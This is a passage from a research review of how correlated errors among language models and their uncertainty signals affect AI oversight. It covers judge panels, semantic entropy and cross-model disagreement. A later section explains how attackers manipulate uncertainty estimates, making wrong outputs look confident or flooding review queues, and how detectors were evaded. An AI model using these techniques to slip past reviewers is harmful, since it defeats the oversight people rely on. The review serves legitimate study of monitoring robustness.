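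Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models' errors more alike. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. It was also about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were average. On the smaller leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a company added only 2.2.

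Some similarities had no visible cause. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A team that chose these two because different companies made them would have found almost none of these shared errors by comparing their answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure compares observed agreement with the agreement that independent errors would produce:

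$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.46. The full version of $\kappa$ also uses the probabilities the models give each option, so that two models that narrowly favor different options don't count as completely disagreeing.

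Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, seems to show the opposite, but its measure of shared errors depends on how often each model fails. The study gave 12 models questions designed to test whether a prominent but misleading detail would sway them. The weaker open models failed on largely the same questions, while the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the least typical set of failures. The study measured overlap by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number that either failed. A model that fails on 10 questions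 therefore can't score above 0.2 against one that fails on 50, even if all 10 are among the 50. The result for Opus may reflect how rarely it failed more than which questions it failed on.

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because some of their wrong answers matched its own, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Judges also favored similar models from outside their own family, and the correlation between similarity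 and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen proved that error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together, and also measured joint failure in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. A statistical model fitted to the error correlations of every pair predicted about eight such problems (2.3%). Its prediction was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated joint failure as the group grew.

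Chen explains the gap with a simple model. With probability $\pi$ a question defeats every model, and otherwise each of $m$ models fails independently with probability $\alpha_0$. The chance that all of them fail is

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}.$$

If $\pi$ is 5% and $\alpha_0$ is 20%, two models both fail 8.8% of the time and three all fail 5.8% of the time. With nine models the figure is almost exactly 5%, and adding more can't reduce it below 5%.

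Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure, because in a large group of models one will usually guess the right option. Chen found that at least one of the 52 models with complete results correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, every model failed the same 10. Most real work has no options to guess from. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, checking the answers by running the code, and all 18 failed the same five.

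These counts are small, and the count of 17 mathematics problems is consistent with a true rate between 3% and 8%. A mistake in the answer key could also make it look as if every model got a question wrong. Chen recorded only whether each answer was right, so the models may have given different wrong answers to some of these problems, in which case their disagreement would have revealed the errors.

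### What makes members more independent

Asking the same judges again in different ways does little to make their errors more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and added randomness to the judges' outputs, and the panel was still equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors and reduced the panel to 1.94 votes. Gleave and Irving likewise found no significant difference when they gave each reward model a different sample of the data.

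Using different models helps considerably more, but errors are only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. The table shows the average correlations.

| Comparison | More alike | Less alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: repeated answers from one model, or different models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Chen: same family or different families, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
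| Chen: same family or different families, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli: same family or different families | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The three most similar pairs of judges in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Family made more difference in the Amazon panel, where three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for three prompts used with a single family.

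Changing the architecture may not be enough to stop models from sharing errors. Kim and colleagues found more similar errors among models with the same base architecture, but such models often share pretraining as well. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis of Mamba models, which process text differently from the usual transformers, suggests that the change in architecture may not make errors much more diverse. Eisenstein and colleagues got clearly better results with different pretraining seeds, but their models still learned from the same text and the same human preferences. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training each reward model on labels from a different group of people, which might remove biases that come from the labels.

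Adding weaker models for the sake of diversity can also reduce accuracy. Chen tried all 455 ways to choose three models from a pool of 15. On the harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, though the gain on mathematics problems was smaller and could have been due to chance.

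Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the judge a small number of correct answers helped more than adding judges. When the model judged itself, with the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed high throughout the extended training. With correct answers for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. Answers in school mathematics are easy to state and compare, so the same fraction may not be enough for tasks where quality is harder to define.

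## Whether language models show uncertainty when they are wrong

A team with only one language model has to look for signs of uncertainty in that model's output. If wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, or the model assigns them low probabilities, the team can find many of them without an answer key. This fails if the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer and assigns it a high probability.

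### From token probabilities to semantic entropy

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which is the simplest estimate of how sure the model is. Long answers score low just because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Wording still affects the result, because a model that divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks unsure even though both answers mean the same thing.

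A team can also ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and measure self-consistency, which is the share that match the most common answer. Matches are easy to count for numbers and multiple-choice options but harder to count for sentences.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and use another language model to compare them. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, calculated with the formula from the first section. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. If token probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the sampled answers can be used instead, which worked about as well.

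Suppose a team asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.5\log_2 0.5-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 1.49\text{ bits}.$$

| Ten answers | Most common answer | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 2 Melbourne | Right | 50% | 1.49 |
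| 9 Canberra, 1 Sydney | Right | 90% | 0.47 |
| 10 Canberra | Right | 100% | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | Wrong | 100% | 0 |

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and says "Sydney" every time, its answers have zero entropy, just as they would if it had correctly said "Canberra" every time. A reviewer who starts with the highest entropy would reach both cases last. More samples help only if the model sometimes answers differently. If it says "Sydney" 95% of the time, the chance that every sample is "Sydney" falls from 60% with ten samples to 8% with 50.

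### Results on ordinary questions

Most tests of these signals report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier also got worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. Semantic entropy sometimes made mistakes because it grouped answers wrongly. For example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

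Later results varied more by task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used semantic entropy as a baseline and reported AUROCs ranging from 0.61 on multiple-choice exam questions to 0.80 on trivia.

Self-consistency predicted correctness less well on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. The rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

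GPT-4.1 gave the least reliable signal. In 77% of its results on the science questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed that strongly in 62% of its results, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those, although its overall accuracy was about the same. Both models are well behind current ones, and Ding's main study included no models trained to reason at length before answering.

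Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample is too small to measure the drop precisely. Its majority answer stayed the same across all the orderings on only 35% of the questions. Teams using multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, because agreement on the letter C may have little to do with the content of option C.

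Even a weak signal can reduce computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once the answers agreed, which used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data or consistent failures of reasoning.

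*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, with five samples per question, had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Average entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but close to zero for both. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the sampled answers did not reveal, but training the classifiers required labelled answers.

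*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. According to Althoubi's summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, with 15 samples per question. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when all the answers have one meaning, and no right answer can have a lower entropy than that. But all four detection methods tested had clear trouble with these errors, even though not all of them were based on consistency.

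How often models make confident errors depends on the questions and the training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruction-tuned ones. In 68% of their confident errors, the instruction-tuned models gave the same made-up name each time they were sampled. These errors were most common on lesser-known subjects.

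Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. All six models that Farquhar and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy still scored about 0.79. The difference may come from newer training methods or from the more obscure questions. If it comes from the questions, an opponent could exploit it just by asking about obscure subjects.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

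A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in repeated attempts and put a short passage before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students face a hard test, and the passage contains spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

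For each model and measure of certainty, one study found the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, meaning the model looked certain. This held whether certainty was measured by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

These percentages could reflect ordinary noise, because any threshold leaves some cases on the wrong side when two groups overlap. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors from the two passages. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, 27% of all the confident errors occurred with both passages. If the confident errors had been picked at random from each set of wrong answers, the expected figure would have been under 4%. The other models showed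 the same pattern, so particular questions tend to produce confident errors even when the surrounding text changes.

This makes the errors easier to exploit. A harmless introduction was enough to cause them, and an opponent who found such an introduction could probably reuse it in a different context. But the passage about the students says they only need to pass, so some of the wrong answers may come from the model imitating a mediocre student, though the child's request contains no such hint.

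Instruction tuning made the model more confident in its errors here too. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about the same share.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that self-consistent errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. Larger models usually make fewer errors overall, so consistency checks would miss a larger share of their errors. Simhi and colleagues found that a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as one with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly more confident. But Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about equally well on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

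Model size may matter more in long responses, where one false claim can lead to another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that larger models were more reliable at the start of a response but that their reliability fell faster as it went on. After a made-up claim, the entropy of the next-token probabilities settled within one token, while the higher risk of another made-up claim lasted up to 23 times as long. In this higher-risk state, semantic entropy raised about 30% fewer alarms, even though there were nearly four times as many made-up claims.

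Althoubi examined the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, so the test compared each model with itself, using eight answers per question. If $n$ of the answers to a question are wrong, and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

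In the example with three answers of "Sydney" and two of "Melbourne", $C$ is $(6+2)/20=0.4$. With ten answers of "Sydney", $C$ is 1. The table shows the average of $C$ over questions with at least two wrong answers. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with open answers, and the other two tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
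|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi kept only questions that had at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. This restriction matters because the models got fewer questions wrong with reasoning, and the questions they still missed may have had more tempting wrong answers. Without reasoning, the larger model's wrong answers matched slightly less often than the smaller one's on all five tests, so size alone did not make errors more repetitive here.

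Reasoning also cut the share of questions answered correctly less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. A reviewer would therefore have fewer errors to find, but repeated sampling would reveal less about each one. A filter tuned with reasoning off can also fail with reasoning on, and vice versa. In the 8B model, high-probability answers were more likely than others to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on.

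### Ambiguous questions

Uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong. Someone who asks how many levels Pac-Man has may want the total (256) or the number before the difficulty stops rising (21). A model that alternates between these answers has high semantic entropy, although both are acceptable.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a system to predict errors from semantic entropy alone. It gave the Pac-Man answer a 74% chance of being wrong. When they added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the predicted chance of error fell to almost zero. Across their data, error rates rose with uncertainty on clear questions but changed little with it on ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that estimates based on consistency or ensembles are guaranteed to track a model's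 lack of knowledge only if the task has no ambiguity or noise.

Their correction helped, though perhaps not mainly because it accounted for ambiguity. They scored how well each method chose answers to reject, from 0 for random to 1 for perfect. On trivia questions, the estimated ambiguity raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76, but the actual ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.67. The estimate probably included other information about which questions were hard. When they combined six uncertainty measures, adding the estimate raised the score only from 0.79 to 0.81.

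Ambiguity can also make uncertainty estimates too low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that models often answer an unclear question under one arbitrary reading and keep to that reading in every sample. The answers then agree, even if the user meant something else. For some models, stated confidence revealed this problem better.

### Asking a second model

A second model might answer differently when the first keeps repeating an error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, and calculated

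$$A=1-\text{average similarity among the model's own answers},$$

$$T=1-\text{average similarity between its answers and those of the set of models}.$$

They treat $A$ as aleatoric uncertainty, $T-A$ as epistemic uncertainty, and $T$ as the total. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney", and of the four models it is compared with, three always answer "Canberra" and one always answers "Sydney". If different cities have a similarity of 0, $A$ is 0 and $T$ is 0.75, so the comparison exposes the error. If all four answer "Sydney", $T$ is also 0, so the comparison misses the error.

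Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two from each of five models, so that the number of answers was equal. On average, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than $A$ on all ten tasks, and the gain reached 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest $A$, wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. On a hard factual test, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

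Despite these gains, the answers a team would accept were not always much more accurate. When the models could decline the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, switching to total uncertainty raised accuracy on the remaining questions from 66.2% to 69.2% for those that combine facts, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.0% for TruthfulQA. The method works best when there is one right answer. Good summaries of an article can differ widely, so disagreement between them is a poor sign of error.

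Gorbett and Jana avoid sampling altogether. A second model reads the first model's answer, and they record the probability it assigns to each token. From these they calculate cross-model perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $T$ is now the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is each token, and $p_v$ is the second model's probability for it. A one-token answer that the second model gives a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that it gives 1% has a perplexity of 100. High perplexity suggests an error.

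Cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The next table covers only pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
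| Semantic entropy of the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Perplexity takes much less computing than the other two signals because no model has to generate further answers. Comparing answers did better on all four tests, especially mathematics. But if the second model is much more accurate, a team could use its answers instead. On MMLU, perplexity worked just as well when the two models had similar accuracy, which is more encouraging.

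Perplexity failed when the models had the same gaps in knowledge. When a Qwen model checked trivia answers from an equally accurate Mistral model, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the Mistral model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

A second model helps less the more often it makes the same errors as the first. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote three versions of a program that all missed the last item in a count, so their semantic entropy was zero. Errors this concentrated were uncommon when the samples came from different models, with only 6% of problems having a dominant group of more than five programs that behaved the same way.

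Ding found more overlap on the science questions. The audit compared GPT-4.1's majority answers to 46 of them with those of three Claude models. The chance rate in the table accounts for how often each model chose each wrong option.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate of same wrong answer | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
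| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The models were also confident in these errors. When both were wrong, average self-consistency was about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for the Claude models. The sample is small, however, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. But Kim and colleagues' much larger study of exam answers, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion.

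Despite this overlap, a second model could still reveal many errors. GPT-4.1 was 48% accurate in the main study, so it probably got about 24 of the 46 questions wrong. Comparing its answers with Haiku's would then expose about 14 of those errors, and comparing them with Opus's would expose about 18. But the Claude models disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 37% to 52% of the questions, and a reviewer would have to check all of those.

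### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty estimates for language models do not measure correctness. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters and measures how spread out they are. Other methods measure the spread using a graph of similarities between answers. They argue that asking a model whether its answer is true tests whether the answer falls in a region of the model's internal states associated with high confidence. None of these methods uses the right answer, so they cannot distinguish an error the model makes consistently from a correct answer it gives consistently. Their criticism does not cover classifiers trained on labelled answers or ensembles of separately trained models.

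They also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For one model, they compared the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the 10% that scored as most uncertain when they asked the model whether its answer was true. The overlap they report implies that the two lists shared only about 15% of their questions, when two random lists would share 10%. A reviewer who can check only a small share of the questions would therefore check mostly different ones depending on the method.

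Checking whether a model's answers are consistent can help find errors, even though consistent answers can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues never claimed to detect systematic errors, and their AUROC of 0.79 covers every kind of error, including those their method cannot detect. They take this as evidence that a large share of models' errors are arbitrary. If so, checking inconsistent answers first will find many more errors than checking answers at random.

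Chen and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages. The figures for self-consistent errors show how this can happen. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If the AUROC is 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for others, the overall score would be 0.79 if 22% of all errors were self-consistent. The figures come from different studies, so 22% is only an illustration, but a score that high is compatible with more than a fifth of errors having zero entropy.

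The reply is therefore convincing when a team uses consistency to decide what to check first, because even a weak ranking beats random choice on ordinary questions. It is much less convincing when a team accepts consistent answers without checking them. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors a method catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers, instead of using a single average. Semantic entropy would catch no self-consistent errors on this test, because any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag every right answer.

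## Whether uncertainty survives an attacker who aims at it

Language models make consistent errors even when nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker who knows that a team reviews the least certain outputs can also manipulate the uncertainty estimates, because the system computes them from an input the attacker may control. They can make a wrong output look certain so that nobody checks it, or make correct outputs look uncertain so that reviewers waste their time. Many attackers only want a wrong answer, and any change in uncertainty is a side effect.

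Much of the evidence comes from studies of image classifiers that are several years old. In most of these studies, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to find a small change to the image, often too small for a person to notice.

### Attackers who ignore uncertainty

Smith and Gal tested whether uncertainty could flag attacks designed only to change the classifier's answer. They used a network that classified photos as cats or dogs, and ran each photo through it 20 times, switching off random neurons each time (dropout). They measured how well two measures of uncertainty, entropy and mutual information, separated attacked photos from ordinary and noisy ones. The ranges below cover different attacks and sizes of change.

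| Attack | Answers changed | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 55–56% | 0.43–0.48 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Many small steps | 90–92% | 0.05–0.07 | 0.66–0.73 |

With the stronger attacks, an attacked photo had higher entropy than a normal one only 5% to 7% of the time. A reviewer who checked the photos from highest entropy to lowest would have reached nearly all the attacked ones last. These attacks raise the probability of one answer, which lowers entropy even though the attacker isn't trying to lower it.

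Mutual information did better because it leaves out ambiguity. Suppose two networks both give an unclear but genuine photo a 60% chance of being a cat. Entropy is 0.97 bits and mutual information is zero. If they give an attacked photo 99% and 85%, entropy is lower, at 0.40 bits, because the average prediction is more certain, but mutual information is 0.06 bits because the networks disagree slightly.

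Smith and Gal explain that attacked images lie away from the natural images the network learned from, where the training data don't determine the answer. But dropout doesn't give high uncertainty everywhere it should. When they mapped a network trained on handwritten digits, they found "holes" where it made very confident predictions on meaningless images, including one it classified as a 2. They suggest that dropout covers only small variations on one trained network. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, closed some of the holes. But they warn that an attacker with full access can still fool dropout networks with changes people cannot see.

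### Why the shape of the data matters

Whether disagreement reveals an attack also depends on how the data are arranged. *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) compared six kinds of model on handwritten digits and two artificial datasets. In one artificial dataset, the points form two crescents that fill a plane, and in the other they lie close to a line within the plane. Natural images are more like the second dataset, because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

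When an ensemble's training data lie near a line, its networks can disagree away from that line. Suppose class A lies to the left of zero on a horizontal line and class B to the right. Three networks separate the classes with boundaries that all cross the line at zero but lean at different angles, so that one unit above the line they are at −1, 0 and 1. If an attacker moves a point at −0.5 on the line straight up by one unit, only one network's answer changes, so the networks disagree. If the attacker instead moves the point along the line to 0.5, all three answers change and disagreement stays at zero.

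This matches what Penrod and colleagues found. On the line dataset, the models differed in how well they resisted changes that pushed points off the line, but all were similarly vulnerable to changes along it. Disagreement was generally the better signal of an attack when the data lay near a line. On the crescents, attacked points ended up near the boundary between classes, and the average entropy of the individual members was more sensitive to them.

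Penrod and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty can generally detect attacks on data such as natural images is too optimistic for a team with a determined opponent. Their image test used only handwritten digits, their attacks did not try to reduce uncertainty, and an attacker can look for changes that keep an image close to natural images.

### Making an error look certain

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues introduced the first well-known defence of this kind, which used the variance across dropout runs to flag attacked CIFAR-10 images. It caught 96% of them, with false alarms on 1% of normal images. Carlini and Wagner soon designed an attack that also kept the variance below the threshold, and it succeeded 98% of the time. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), who recount this exchange in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, add that the attack needed a notably large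 change to the image. They also describe a 2018 attack called High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty, which raises confidence in a wrong answer above 95% while keeping uncertainty no higher than for the original image.

The change is probably large because the attacker has to both fool the classifier and avoid detection. As the rankings of attacked test sets suggested, an attack that stops just past the decision boundary is easy to spot, so the attacker has to push the image further beyond it.

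Ledda and colleagues describe an attack that doesn't need to cross the boundary, because it leaves the system's answer unchanged and only lowers the reported uncertainty. This helps an attacker when the answer is already wrong or the input is unlike the system's training data. For example, a crowd-counting system might undercount in bad weather, and police would normally disregard the count because of its high uncertainty. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty, the police may trust the wrong count.

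The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. Ensembles of five separately trained networks were the least robust. The ensembles and dropout networks started with similar uncertainty, but the attacks reduced the variance to around $10^{-6}$ for the ensembles and $10^{-4}$ for dropout. When the researchers added images from unfamiliar classes and attacked those images, large enough changes made the systems reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

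Ensembles may have done worse because the attacker knew all five networks exactly. Dropout produces a new random version of the network on each run, so a change to the input that makes one set of versions agree may not work as well on the next. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust. Smith and Gal found that combining networks closes holes, but their attackers were not trying to make the networks agree, so the two results don't conflict.

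In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) measured how this kind of attack affects human review. They showed letters to systems trained on handwritten digits, and house numbers to systems trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. No answer could be right, so a good system would reject every image and pass it to an expert. Each system rejected any image it classified with less than 90% confidence.

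| Method | Letters rejected, before attack | After | House numbers rejected, before attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 39–43% |
| Ensemble trained against attacks | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

DUQ measures how far an input is from the centre of each class. DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process (described earlier) to a neural network. No method consistently withstood the attack. SNGP rejected nine in ten of the house numbers before the attack and almost none after it. DUE held up well on house numbers but failed on letters. When Zeng and colleagues let the attacker make changes four times as large, DUQ's rejection rate for house numbers fell to 4%.

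The ensembles look fairly robust in this table, but Zeng and colleagues tested them with a weaker attack, which took one step instead of the ten used on the other methods. The results therefore don't show that ensembles are safer, and they are compatible with Ledda and colleagues' finding that a more thorough attack defeats ensembles.

### Making correct outputs look uncertain

An attacker can also waste reviewers' time. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses uncertainty to decide which automated diagnoses need a doctor's attention. If someone raises the uncertainty of every case, doctors have to examine many that need no further work. Ledda and colleagues described this attack only in theory in 2023, but several of the same researchers later carried it out. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2025)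 reports an attack on a system that labels every pixel of a photo with one of 21 classes. The attack pushed the average entropy of almost every photo above 2.5, where the highest possible value was 3.04 (measured with natural logarithms).

The study also describes a more selective attack by Galil and El-Yaniv from 2021, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing any answers. A team that monitors only accuracy would notice nothing, but reviewers who start with the least confident answers would tend to see correct ones first. The attacker has to know which answers are wrong, whereas someone who only wants to flood the review queue does not. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) sets up a similar test for language models. One model writes prompts meant to make another unsure when it is right and confident when it is wrong,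 without changing its accuracy.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state in their answers. They altered questions slightly, for instance with synonyms or typing errors. They mainly tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, both far behind current models, on medical exam questions, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. The attacks needed only the model's replies, so an attacker could use them against a service that shows users a confidence score.

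One attack replaced, swapped or deleted words at random and kept the changes that helped. It lowered stated confidence on 43% of questions, by an average of 18 percentage points on those questions. The attack affected more questions, 52% to 71%, when prompts asked for a confidence score at each step of the reasoning.

But the same attack changed 42% of the answers that had been right. Reviewers would need to see those cases, so this was not a pure flooding attack. In some settings, stated confidence would have given reviewers little warning of the new errors. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step about the medical questions, the attack changed 86% of its right answers but lowered its average stated confidence only from 89% to 81%. Some of the altered questions may no longer have meant quite the same thing, since the attack could delete words.

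Obadinma and Zhu also found strings of words that lower confidence when added to the system prompt, the instructions that come before every user's question. An attacker would need access to those instructions, but a single change could then affect the confidence scores for everyone's questions. Across all their attacks, average confidence fell by up to 30%. Most of the common defences they tried did little or made things worse.

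### Does training against attacks help?

Ledda and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion for image classifiers. They argue that adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks that change a classifier's answer, also protects its uncertainty estimates, without any defence designed for that purpose. Adversarial training alters the training images to cause errors and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway.

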